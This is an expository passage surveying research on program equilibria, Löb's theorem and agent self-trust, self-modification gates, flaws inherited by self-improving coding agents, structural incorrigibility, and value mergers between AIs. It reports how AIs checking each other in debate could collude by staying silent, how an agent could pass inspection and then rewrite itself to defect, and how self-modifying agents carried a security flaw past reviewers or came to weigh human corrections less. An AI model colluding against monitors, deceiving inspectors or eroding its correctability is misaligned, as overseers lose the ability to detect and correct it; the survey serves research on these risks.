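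The second test needs a stronger set of axioms. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates, so proving that FairBot's search fails requires assuming that PA is consistent. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot runs its second search in PA+1, which is PA with this assumption added.

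Barasz and colleagues argue that defecting against a program that always cooperates is not necessarily unkind, because the program need not be anything that deserves consideration. For example, a cold virus that could mutate into something worse, but doesn't, is formally a CooperateBot, and people don't repay it by deliberately infecting their friends. This argument is less reassuring when the unconditional cooperator acts for a person. PrudentBot would exploit the users of the "moral" AI that Ao and Wu studied.

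No program does best against every opponent, because for any program X, somebody could write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. Barasz and colleagues do not claim that rational agents will cooperate in practice. Their result requires a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and may require computations too long for anyone to carry out.

### Proofs of limited length

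FairBot as described is not a working program, because no algorithm can decide for every statement whether PA proves it. Critch studied a version that checks only proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none. Later papers call it DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". The original form of Löb's theorem does not cover DupocBot, because reasoning about a short proof may take a longer proof.

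Critch therefore proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a length limit that grows fast enough with k. Suppose the proof system can show, for all k, that if p(k) has a proof within f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then it can prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. So two DupocBots cooperate once their limits are large enough. Their limits and code can differ, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will.

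PrudentBot is harder to bound. To cooperate with DupocBot, it must prove that DupocBot's search fails against DefectBot, and nobody knows whether a proof of that failure fits within the same length limit. Duclaux and colleagues built a bounded PrudentBot but could not settle whether it cooperates with DupocBot, or even with a copy of itself.

Searching through all proofs of a useful length is also impractically slow, since the number of possible texts grows exponentially with the length k. In a 2013 tournament for programs that could read each other's source code, attempts to analyse opponents went badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the top three finishers ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

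### Simulating the opponent

A program could instead run its opponent to see what it does. But if both programs do this, each run starts another and neither program ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a solution in 2019. His program cooperates with probability ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent to see how it would play against his program, and copies that move. Oesterheld (2022) calls this program the ε-grounded Fair Bot, shortened here to "grounded FairBot", in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*.

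When two grounded FairBots with the same e meet, each program run in the chain has a chance e of ending it. The chain ends after 1/e runs on average, always with a move to cooperate. Each earlier program copies the move of the program it simulated, so both players always cooperate.

A program that always defects still gains something against the grounded FairBot, which sometimes cooperates without checking its opponent. The defector earns 3 with probability e and 1 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 3e + (1 − e) = 1 + 2e. Cooperating earns 2, so defecting does no better than cooperating as long as e is at most one half.

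Mixing the two actions doesn't help either. With these payoffs, a player's expected payoff is 1, plus twice the probability that the other player cooperates, minus the probability that it cooperates itself. If a program cooperates with probability r, the grounded FairBot cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)r, and the program earns 1 + 2e + (1 − 2e)r. When e is below one half, this rises with r, so always cooperating is the best reply. The limit on e depends on the payoffs, and is two thirds with Oesterheld's payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

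A smaller e reduces what a defector can gain but makes the simulations longer. With e = 0.01, a defector earns only 1.02, but two grounded FairBots need an average of 100 program runs each to reach a decision. With e = 0.4, a defector earns 1.8, and the FairBots need an average of 2.5 runs each.

The table compares the programs by the payoff that each one on the left earns against the opponents along the top.

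| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Its own copy | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Grounded FairBot** | 2 | 1 − e | 2 | 2 |

The last column matters if developers choose their methods independently. Oesterheld showed that simulation-based and proof-based programs cooperate with each other. If FairBot cooperates, the grounded FairBot copies it, so a proof that the grounded FairBot cooperates would make its own conclusion true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. PrudentBot needs a small change because the grounded FairBot occasionally cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot has to accept opponents that defect against DefectBot with a probability of at least, say, 90%, which works as long as e is no more than 10%.

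### Checking the theory by machine

Arguments about programs that reason about each other are easy to get wrong. Duclaux and colleagues therefore wrote the theory in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. Language-model agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines over about two months, and the kernel checked their proofs too. The work also disproved a published claim. Critch, Dennis and Russell stated in 2022 that a program called DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot, but DIMCID defects against everyone when the length limit is large enough.

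The same project answered an open question from 2022 about what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. CupodBot's code is DupocBot's with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped throughout. The proof system treats the two actions alike, so swapping them in any valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions when they meet. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, which gives CupodBot the worst payoff. This holds for any limit on proof length, as long as both programs have the same limit.

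Duclaux and colleagues then asked which programs would spread through a population. They used eight programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and four that simulate how the opponent treats simpler programs. One of the four, TitForTatBot, does whatever the opponent would do to CooperateBot. The payoffs were 3 for defecting on a cooperator and 2 for mutual cooperation, as here, but 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector.

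The equilibria fell into three groups. Players always cooperated in the first and always defected in the second. The third contained a single equilibrium, in which they both cooperated with probability 11/18 and earned 1.5 on average. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submitted DupocBot with a probability of at least one ninth.

The researchers used replicator dynamics to see which equilibrium a population would reach. In this model, a program's share of the population grows when it earns more than the population average. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation. In 955 of them, DupocBot survived alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. DefectBot could easily exploit a population made up only of CooperateBots, but no program in the set can earn more against DupocBot than DupocBot earns against itself.

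The result held up fairly well when the setup changed. After the researchers added two "trolls", one that defects only against DupocBot and one that defects only against CupodBot, 97.5% of populations still reached full cooperation. The outcomes of two pairings among the original eight depend on an unsolved problem about proof lengths. Assuming the opposite answer lowered the share of populations reaching full cooperation from 100% to 95.9%.

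### When agents know only part of the code

Agents will rarely see each other's complete code. They may know only that they share a base model, or they may be able to test each other without looking inside. Duclaux and colleagues model this partial transparency by giving each program a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be. The program adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold α, its level of caution.

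Transparency, t, is the average share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. At t = 0 the signal gives no information about the opponent, and at t = 1 it identifies the opponent exactly. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits of information, so t = 0.48 corresponds to about 1.4 bits. The researchers tried behavioural signals, which make programs that act alike hard to tell apart, and syntactic signals, which do the same for programs whose code looks alike.

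Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency (t) rose. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at t = 0.47. At t = 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was possible.

| Caution α | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
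| **Behavioural signals** | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 1 |
| **Syntactic signals** | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1 |

Below these thresholds, populations almost always ended in mutual defection. In a few narrow ranges with behavioural signals, they never settled, and both players cooperated only about 20% of the time. At or above the thresholds, every population reached full cooperation.

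Duclaux and colleagues regard this as a warning, because in the situations that concern them, cooperation between agents is collusion. Suppose two AIs are meant to expose each other's errors in a debate. If each is tempted to report the other, but both would prefer that neither did, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means staying silent. If both cooperate, the debate doesn't expose their errors. If transparency makes silence easier to sustain, people who design such checks should limit what the agents can learn about each other. For agents that represent rival firms in an honest negotiation, the same finding would be a reason to increase transparency.

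The thresholds should not guide any real design, because they come from eight hand-written programs and the measure of transparency treats all eight as equally likely. They also assume one answer to the unsolved problem about proof lengths. Under the opposite assumption, more cautious programs can also cooperate fully in some ranges of low transparency, separated from the high range by gaps, so reducing transparency a little could make collusion possible. Duclaux and colleagues expect language models to collude more when they know more about each other, but their experiments did not involve language models.

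### Language models as authors of programs

Language models can write programs for these games and read their opponents' programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing how well models understand the programs they read. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time when the researchers removed comments and disguised the strategies' names, and 84.2% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Programs that used randomness were harder to predict.

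The models' task was easier than FairBot's. They had to predict how a program treats one simple, fixed opponent, while FairBot has to predict a program that is reading FairBot's code at the same time.

In the second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, both agents submitted a program, and the two programs played ten rounds. Before writing its next program, each agent could study the other's previous one. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0.

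In GPT-4o's classification of the programs, the deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints regularly. They did not gain much from it, and both they and the plain maximisers took only moderate advantage of the cooperative agents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner applied replicator dynamics to the average payoffs, both an all-cooperative and an all-deceptive population were stable.

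In the Coin Game, where two players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's coins, the plain maximisers displaced both other types. The cooperative agents may have done better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because simple reciprocal strategies work well in it, and the model's training data probably included many of them.

It is also unclear how much the agents' cooperation depended on reading code. Their programs examined the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and came to rely on the history of play, as in tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Such strategies can work in repeated games without access to code.

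### Strategies in plain language

Glass replaces the code with a written description of each strategy. In this game one player, the dictator, has a sum of money and can either split it equally with the other player or keep it all. A language model interprets both players' descriptions to determine which choice the dictator's strategy implies. Each strategy plays both roles against every strategy, including itself.

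Glass entered nine strategies in the first tournament, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the interpreter. "Mirror", which shares with exactly the strategies that would share with it, came first. "Generous", which always shares, came eighth, and "Selfish", which always takes, came last. Eight of the nine strategies shared with Mirror, but only Generous shared with Selfish. Glass found that conditional cooperators consistently did best across his tournaments.

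The payoffs favour this result. Each player's utility is the logarithm of 1 plus the money received, so each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before. Splitting 60 units equally, rather than keeping them all, lowers the dictator's utility by about 0.68 and raises the recipient's by about 3.43. A strategy therefore gains overall even if it has to share with five others to get one more to share with it.

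Two strategies designed to protect cooperation took from each other because they differed in how they treated Generous. "Cooperation coalition" takes from Generous because Generous rewards exploiters, while "Chivalry" takes from any strategy that would take from an unconditional cooperator.

When Mirror meets its own copy, sharing and taking are both consistent with its rule. FairBot needs Löb's theorem to settle the same case, but the language model judged that Mirror should share. Such judgement can handle different wordings of the same strategy but may misread some. The design also guarantees that every strategy does what its description implies, because the interpreter makes the decisions, whereas a real agent may describe itself as a Mirror and then take the money.

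### Neural networks cannot be read like source code

Nobody can read the billions of weights in a neural network the way they can read a short program. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge this gap between their toy programs and language models. CliqueBot's test would still work, because one can check that two sets of weights are identical without understanding them. But two agents with the same weights may have different instructions and memories, and even slightly retraining one would break the match.

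A less brittle test measures how similar two agents are. In a design that Oesterheld and co-authors published in 2023, each agent receives a single number measuring how similar the two are and uses it to set its probability of cooperating. An agent that switches to defection becomes less similar to its partner, so the partner becomes less likely to cooperate.

How well this works depends on how easily a defector can pass as similar. Suppose each agent cooperates whenever the measurement classes the other as similar, which happens with probability p when both agents follow this rule and with probability q when the other is a disguised defector. Two agents that follow the rule each get an expected payoff of 1 + p, while the defector gets 1 + 2q. Defecting therefore brings no advantage as long as p is at least 2q, the same condition that determined whether an agent should rewrite its goals or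 fake the rewrite. A measurement that only compares weights might not meet this condition, since a small change in the weights could make an agent defect.

An agent can also let a short program make its decision, as the agents in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's work did. The other agent can then read the program and ignore the network that wrote it. It still needs assurance that the program will make the move and that the network cannot override it.

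Testing an agent is a limited substitute for reading its code. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always change its action without changing what the other observes, transparency adds no new outcomes in equilibria where players don't randomise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players therefore still defect. This result applies to an agent that can distinguish a test from a real encounter, because it can cooperate in the test and defect afterwards. Tools that examine a network's internal computations might eventually reveal such a plan, and Duclaux and colleagues expect them to help agents reason about each other. But an agent that can rewrite itself could pass inspection with no plan to defect, then change its code before the game.

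## Trusting an agent that will rewrite itself

An agent's code shows how the agent will behave only until the agent changes it. Suppose agent B reads agent A's code on Monday, sees that A cooperates with cooperators, and agrees to a deal that runs until Friday. If A rewrites itself on Tuesday, it is no longer running the code B read. To rely on A for the whole week, B has to know which changes A would accept, and which further changes the new A would accept.

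A has the same difficulty with its own future self. Everitt and colleagues showed that a realistic agent chooses only successors that serve its present goals, but their agent always finds the best action, so they did not have to explain how it could tell what a successor would do. A real agent has to work this out with limited computing power, often for a successor more capable than itself. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that when an agent is part of the world it reasons about, its future self is just another part of the environment.

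The agent can't require a full prediction of its successor's actions before trusting it, because a successor it could fully predict would be no smarter than it is. Instead, it needs reasons to trust that the successor will use its intelligence to pursue the agent's goals. Researchers call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. People do something similar when they plan a route through a new city and leave the details to their later selves.

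### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff formalized the problem in 2013 by studying agents that act only on what they can prove. They wanted an agent that could approve a successor much like itself, which could approve another, and so on. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this an agent tiling itself, because the same pattern repeats.

Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system S that contains Peano arithmetic (PA), and takes an action only after proving in S that the action is safe. The agent is deciding whether to create a successor that runs faster but uses the same system and follows the same rule.

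1. The agent can prove that the successor will take an action only if S proves that action safe.
2. It cannot check the successor's future actions one by one, because it does not know what they will be. It needs an argument that covers all of them.
3. The argument requires the statement "if S proves this action safe, then it is safe" for every possible action.
4. By Löb's theorem, S can prove this for every action only if it proves every action safe, including the dangerous ones.

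A system that proves only true statements cannot provide what step 3 requires, so the agent cannot approve the successor. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, would also force the agent to reject an exact copy of itself.

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant that reasons in a formal system S. If the assistant reports a proof that some action is safe, the machine can't act until it has checked the proof line by line, even though it knows that the assistant reasons correctly in S. The machine can't fully trust itself either. It may have a short proof that a much longer proof exists, but be unable to act because writing out the longer one would take too much time.

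Both cases can easily be fixed by letting the machine act whenever it proves that a safety proof exists. Weaver describes two other cases that this does not fix. The machine may prove "either the action is safe, or S proves that it is safe" without being able to prove either half. Or it may be able to prove that, for every number n, S proves step n of a plan safe, but not that all the steps are safe.

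A consistent system S that contains PA cannot always go from proving that it can prove a statement for each number to proving that the statement holds for all numbers. For example, S can show that, for each number n, it proves "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in S". Either a finite check confirms the statement, or n does encode such a proof, in which case S is inconsistent and proves everything. If S could then conclude that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction, it would have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

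The same obstacle arises between agents. If A and B both reason in S, neither can prove that the other's conclusions are true in general. Two FairBots can still cooperate because each has to prove only one statement, about the other's next move. Trusting a partner for the whole week is harder, because the partner will make many decisions that nobody can list on Monday.

### Ways round the obstacle and their costs

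One solution is for each agent to give its successor a weaker proof system than its own. Let T₀ be PA, let T₁ be PA plus the assumption that whatever PA proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₃ can approve a successor that reasons in T₂, which can approve one in T₁, which can approve one in T₀, but an agent in T₀ can't approve a successor. An agent that starts at T₁₀₀₀ therefore gets a thousand rewrites, and even fixing a typo uses one up. These levels also rule out mutual trust. If A reasons in T₅ and B in T₃, A can trust B's proofs but B can't trust A's, and if they are on the same level, neither can trust the other.

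An agent could avoid running out of levels by trusting its successors without any proof. Demski and Garrabrant warn that such agents tend to be consistent but unreliable, and may put off a task forever. In the procrastination paradox, an agent must press a button once, at any time. It reasons that its successor will press the button, so it does not need to. The successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

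Weaver's solution keeps the system at full strength and changes what the agent has to prove. He calls a statement assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. An agent that has proved P may infer that P is assertible, but it may not infer P from the fact that P is assertible. The extended system can then prove that all of its own theorems are assertible. So if an agent's rule is to act when the statement "this action is safe" is assertible, it can rely on a successor that uses the same system. This also solves the case of many steps, because under Weaver's axioms, if each statement in the series is assertible, so is the statement that all of them hold.

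The agent can no longer conclude that the action is safe, only that its safety is assertible, and whoever wrote the agent's rule has to accept that as good enough. Weaver proves that if the original axioms are true, the system never declares a false statement of arithmetic assertible. This is some reassurance, but the agent's own system cannot prove it, so people have to make the argument from outside that system.

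The agent also cannot use the usual assumption that every statement is either assertible or not. Weaver's system can refute the sentence "this sentence is not assertible" without contradiction, but if the assumption were added, the system would imply that a contradiction is assertible.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) uses logics of knowledge and belief instead of proof. Löb's theorem would normally prevent an agent from believing "if I believe P, then P is true" unless it already believes P. Ahrenbach traces this problem to a combination of assumptions, including positive introspection, which says that if an agent believes something, it also believes that it believes it. His two "Löb-safe" logics avoid the problem by dropping this assumption. In one, an agent believes P only if its beliefs don't rule out that it knows P. The other requires only that its knowledge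 not rule this out. But in both logics, an agent may know something without knowing that it knows it.

This does not help an agent that believes exactly what it can prove in PA. Whenever PA proves P, it also proves that P is provable, so the agent necessarily has positive introspection.

Both logics also face an older paradox, a version of which Richard Montague published in 1963. It uses a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know this sentence". In both logics, whatever an agent knows is true, so if the agent knew the sentence, it would be true and the agent would not know it. The agent therefore does not know the sentence, which makes the sentence true. But this argument proves the sentence, and in both logics the agent knows whatever can be proved, so the agent does know it. Avoiding the contradiction requires a further restriction, for example on self-reference, which Ahrenbach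 wants to allow. He leaves open whether agents that use his logics would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, because an agent can be 99% sure of its successor's judgement without claiming to prove it sound. However, he did not show that such agents would tile. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory. In that theory, an agent decides in advance how it will respond to every observation it might make. With ten possible observations and three actions, it has 59,049 plans to compare. Demski and Garrabrant object that the agent's earlier, less capable self has to make this comparison.

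### Treating a successor as another player

The forum post *Self-modification as a game theory problem* argues that trusting one's successor and trusting another agent are the same problem. In both cases, an agent needs assurance that a program too complex for it to fully understand will act in its favour. The post therefore suggests that an agent evaluate proposed changes to itself with the same code it uses to play games against others. If this is right, any good theory of cooperation between agents is also a theory of stable self-modification, and neither problem can be much easier than the other. The post also suggests that the reasoning that lets two FairBots cooperate might help an agent trust its successor.

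The Löbian obstacle arises both when an agent trusts its own successor and when it trusts another agent, but commenters pointed out that only the other agent can hand over fake code. An agent that writes its own successor knows what it wrote, and can run the successor in a closed test environment without any memories of the outside world.

A comment under the post outlines how two agents could avoid the problem of forgery by building a successor together. They agree on a design, build the joint agent in a place that both can monitor, gradually transfer all their resources to it, and shut down. The joint agent then pursues a combination of their goals, weighted as they have agreed. Neither has to prove that it is trustworthy, because each can see what they are building.

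Transferring resources gradually limits what either agent can gain by cheating. Suppose each has 100 units, and they take turns handing one unit at a time to a joint agent. An agent that stops early gains at most one unit. In an ordinary repeated game, the threat of punishment fails in the last round, but here the joint agent holds nearly all 200 units by then and can enforce the final transfers.

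This works only for resources that both sides can see. An agent that declares 100 units but owns 150 will still have 50 when the other has shut down. One commenter also worried that an agent could agree to switch off at the same moment as its partner and then stay on. It could do little without a hidden reserve, but its partner has no way to be sure that it doesn't have one.

Hidden information causes a similar problem during the bargaining. Suppose A demands a larger share because it claims to have a war advantage that would disappear if revealed. B could promise A a larger share if the claim passes an agreed check, and build this promise into the joint agent while A watches. Critics in the comments replied that A weakens its position just by mentioning the advantage. They added that the check would need a neutral judge with access to both sides' secrets and enough power to prevent cheating.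 The two agents would then need something like the joint agent before they could bargain over it.

The political scientist James Fearon concluded that private information and an inability to commit are practically the only things that can lead rational states to fight instead of striking a deal. Jointly building a successor is a promising way for two agents to solve the commitment problem, but it does much less about private information. It also leaves the Löbian obstacle in place. If the successor can rewrite itself, both agents that built it have to trust versions of it that they will never see.

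### Automatic checks on changes

Today's self-modifying agents test a proposed change rather than prove that their successors are safe. An automatic gate, such as a set of tests or a reviewing model, decides whether to accept the change. A could try to reassure B by showing B this gate and promising to accept only changes that pass. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what any such gate can guarantee.

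A gate, the program that decides whether to accept a proposed change, is sound if it accepts only real improvements and complete if it accepts all of them. No gate that always reaches a decision can be both for every possible change. The proof works for any standard that depends only on how the new version behaves and that some versions meet better than others. Suppose agent A currently defects against agent B, and a new version counts as an improvement if it cooperates. Somebody proposes a version that first runs the gate on itself, then defects if the gate accepts it and cooperates if the gate rejects it. The gate must therefore either accept a defector or reject a cooperator.

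The limit still holds if the gate decides partly at random, with an error rate of up to one third. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the troublesome version harder to write, but that version still exists. The result concerns the worst case, and Moser and colleagues say it does not stop people from building useful gates. It also leaves open the case of gates that consult a person.

A sound gate would be enough for B, because B loses nothing if A turns down some good changes. A can have a sound gate by accepting only changes that come with a proof of improvement, as the Gödel machine does. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate makes A miss infinitely many real improvements. If the new version will itself approve further changes based on proofs, A may also run into the Löbian obstacle when trying to prove that the change is an improvement.

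A gate can be both sound and complete for what it measures if it gives each version a fixed time to finish its tasks and considers a fixed number of proposals. Moser and colleagues describe a series of updates that raise the measured score while making the agent less capable. Suppose the first version can solve all ten tasks, but too slowly to count, so it scores 0. Each update makes the agent fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the agent can solve has fallen from 10 to 5, even though nobody has tried to fool the gate. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

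### Faults that later versions inherit

A faulty version can also pass its faults on to later versions. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run) that secretly added a flaw to other programs and to every new version of itself. Inspecting the source code would not reveal the flaw, because the compiler added it during compilation.

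Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, tested whether self-modifying coding agents could carry a flaw forward in a similar way. They studied Hyperagents, its predecessor the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA). Each system improved itself over several generations on the contaminated test tasks mentioned earlier. They then gave the resulting agents ordinary programming tasks and counted how often the agents' code left out a standard security check.

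In seven of the eleven main runs, the evolved agent left out the check in all 30 attempts. It never left out the check in the other four runs, which all used the Darwin Gödel Machine, and neither did agents that had evolved on clean tasks. When the check was only a small part of a larger job, the flawed agents still left it out in 10 to 15 of 15 attempts, while the original agents never left it out. The flawed agents still completed these jobs, so a user who looked only at the results would not have noticed the flaw.

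Roesner and Kohno then let one flawed agent from each system keep improving itself on different kinds of tests. The table shows how many of 30 attempts at ordinary tasks still had the flaw afterwards.

| Tests used for further improvement | Darwin Gödel Machine | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated tests | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Clean tests | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| General security tests | 27 | 30 | 30 |
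| Tests aimed at this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Clean tests did not penalise the flaw, so nothing pushed the agents to remove it. The general security tests had little effect because, although they included a task on the missing check, its wording often failed to trigger the flaw. The flaw became less common only when the researchers designed tests knowing which flaw they were looking for. Even then, only Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction completely. SICA kept a milder version, and the Darwin Gödel Machine added a safe tool but left the unsafe one in place.

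SICA's committee of three language-model reviewers, which examines each proposed change, let the flaw through. In one run, the agent flagged the new instruction as bad for security and proposed softening it. The committee requested only simpler wording, and the instruction stayed. When Roesner and Kohno added a reviewer with the power to veto insecure changes, that reviewer first judged the change harmless because the tests required it. One generation later it called for a safer version, and all the resulting code was safe.

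These are demonstrations with a few runs each, and the strongest model in them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from late 2025. Several other flaws the researchers tried did not take hold. The Darwin Gödel Machine picked up the flaw only after they changed its instructions, which had discouraged changes tailored to particular tasks. Every task in the test set was contaminated, and nobody knows whether a few contaminated tasks among many clean ones would have the same effect. Unlike Thompson's flaw, these were visible to anyone who read the agent's new instructions or tools. So it is not enough for B to inspect A once, before it starts to change, but inspecting every new version might catch many such flaws.

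### Losing the ability to be corrected

Removing an inherited flaw requires that the agent still respond to correction. A realistic agent might resist correction because it wants to keep its goals. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that a self-modifying agent could also lose the ability to respond to correction without wanting to. They call this structural incorrigibility.

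A self-modifying agent could become harder to correct in several ways. If it simplifies its internal concepts to do better at its task, it might discard the ones it needs to understand a complaint about, say, deception. If it learns from both task rewards and human corrections, it might repeatedly revise its learning rule to give corrections a little less weight because this raises its task score. It would keep getting better at its work, but the same correction would change it less after each revision. Finally, the part of the agent that approves changes might come to reject those that would make it easier to correct. Tests of the agent's present behaviour could miss all of these problems.

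Some related evidence comes from ordinary machine learning, where neural networks trained for a long time on changing tasks can lose their ability to learn new ones. Wang and colleagues' own evidence is weak. They trained a small model on an artificial task, either up to a fixed limit or well beyond it. Accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%. They then gave both models the same batch of corrections, which improved performance on new examples by 0.0050 in the first and 0.0044 in the second. This difference is much smaller than the reported spread of 0.003 to 0.004 in each figure. The second model was also just trained for longer and did not modify itself. Wang and colleagues present the experiment as a toy illustration, and their argument rests mostly on its reasoning.

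Wang and colleagues propose that an agent accept a change to itself only if the change passes two tests. It must not make the agent worse at its task, and it must keep the agent's responsiveness to correction above a set minimum. To measure that responsiveness, testers would give the new version a fixed set of corrections and see whether its behaviour also changed in cases the corrections did not mention. The agent must not be able to edit these tests, or it could remove them when they blocked a change, so Wang and colleagues suggest enforcing them through separate software, hardware or outside approval.

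Wang and colleagues accept as a fair objection that keeping an agent correctable may make it less capable. They compare this trade-off to keeping a safe braking distance. Evidence that A is still correctable could also be useful to B, because a promise by A's principal to fix any misconduct means little if A no longer responds to correction. But B would also have to trust the principal, who could use the same control to make A break its deal with B.

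## Negotiating a merger of values

Two agents that build a joint successor have to agree on its goals. If their own goals differ, the successor has to pursue a compromise, and an agreement to create such a successor is called a value merger. A merger could replace a long series of deals between agents that remain suspicious of each other, but the compromise is harder to specify than it seems.

### Trade or merge

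In *trade or merge?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, Wei Dai (2008) compared AIs with companies. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcement, and they miss some good deals because each side hides information. Merging avoids some of these costs but adds agency costs, the losses that arise when the people running an organisation pursue their own aims.

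Dai argued that two AIs could avoid agency costs by creating a third that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, then transferring all their information and assets to it. The new AI would have no other aims, so the original AIs would have to check it only once, while building it. That check is harder if the new AI can rewrite itself, but without a merger the two AIs would have to keep checking each other for as long as they traded. Suppose suspicion loses them 0.01 per round and another round follows with probability 0.95. The expected total loss is 0.01/(1 − 0.95) = 0.2, so a merger is worthwhile if it loses them less than that.

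Agents could also do without the third AI and instead rewrite themselves to pursue the common goal, perhaps with a trusted outsider to verify the change. Dai suggested that any society of AIs might eventually merge into a single agent. If they merged by rewriting themselves, however, merging might stop at two groups, because no outsider would be left to verify the final merger.

The idea later became known as a values handshake. LessWrong illustrates it with an essay by Scott Alexander in which an AI that wants paperclips meets one that wants thumbtacks. Both know that the first has a 60% chance of winning a war between them. They therefore rewrite themselves into one AI that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. This avoids the losses of a war, which could also leave the winner too weak to resist a third party.

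A merger can also do better than a treaty that divides the territory. Suppose half of the resources yield two paperclips or one thumbtack per unit, and the other half yield one paperclip or two thumbtacks. If each AI takes half of each kind and works alone, together they produce an average of 0.75 paperclips and 0.75 thumbtacks per unit of resources. A merged AI that values both products equally puts each resource to its best use and produces 1 of each. Two separate AIs could get the same result by swapping resources, but only if each trusted the other to deliver.

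### Dividing the gains

Suppose agents A and B are dividing one unit of resources, and each agent's utility equals its share. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning and B has a 40% chance, but the fight destroys a fifth of the unit. Fighting therefore gives A an expected utility of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and B an expected utility of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. These are their fallbacks, which they can expect without a deal. Avoiding the fight saves 0.20, which they can share.

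The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, maximises the product of the two agents' gains over their fallbacks. If A gets x and B gets 1 − x, the product is (x − 0.48)(0.68 − x), which is highest halfway between 0.48 and 0.68. A therefore gets 0.58 and B gets 0.42.

| | A's share | B's share | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal split** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0036 |
| **Nash solution** | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.0100 |
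| **Split by chance of winning** | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.0096 |

Both agents prefer any of these deals to fighting. Nash showed that his solution is the only one that meets four conditions. It wastes nothing, treats agents in identical positions alike, doesn't depend on the scale used to measure utility, and doesn't change when somebody removes options that the agents would not have chosen. Some economists reject one of these conditions and prefer other rules, such as giving both sides the same gain in utility. In this example that rule also gives 0.58 and 0.42.

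### Why a weighted sum can give one side everything

After agreeing on these shares, A and B might build a joint agent that maximises 0.58 times A's utility plus 0.42 times B's. That agent would spend the whole unit on A's goal, because doing so scores 0.58, while spending it all on B's goal scores 0.42 and any division scores something in between. B would get nothing from the merger and would have done better to fight.

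With equal weights, every division scores the same, so the joint agent has no reason to choose 58–42. If B's goal then took slightly more resources to pursue than expected, the joint agent would again put everything into A's. To get the agreed division, the contract needs diminishing returns, a lottery or a fixed split.

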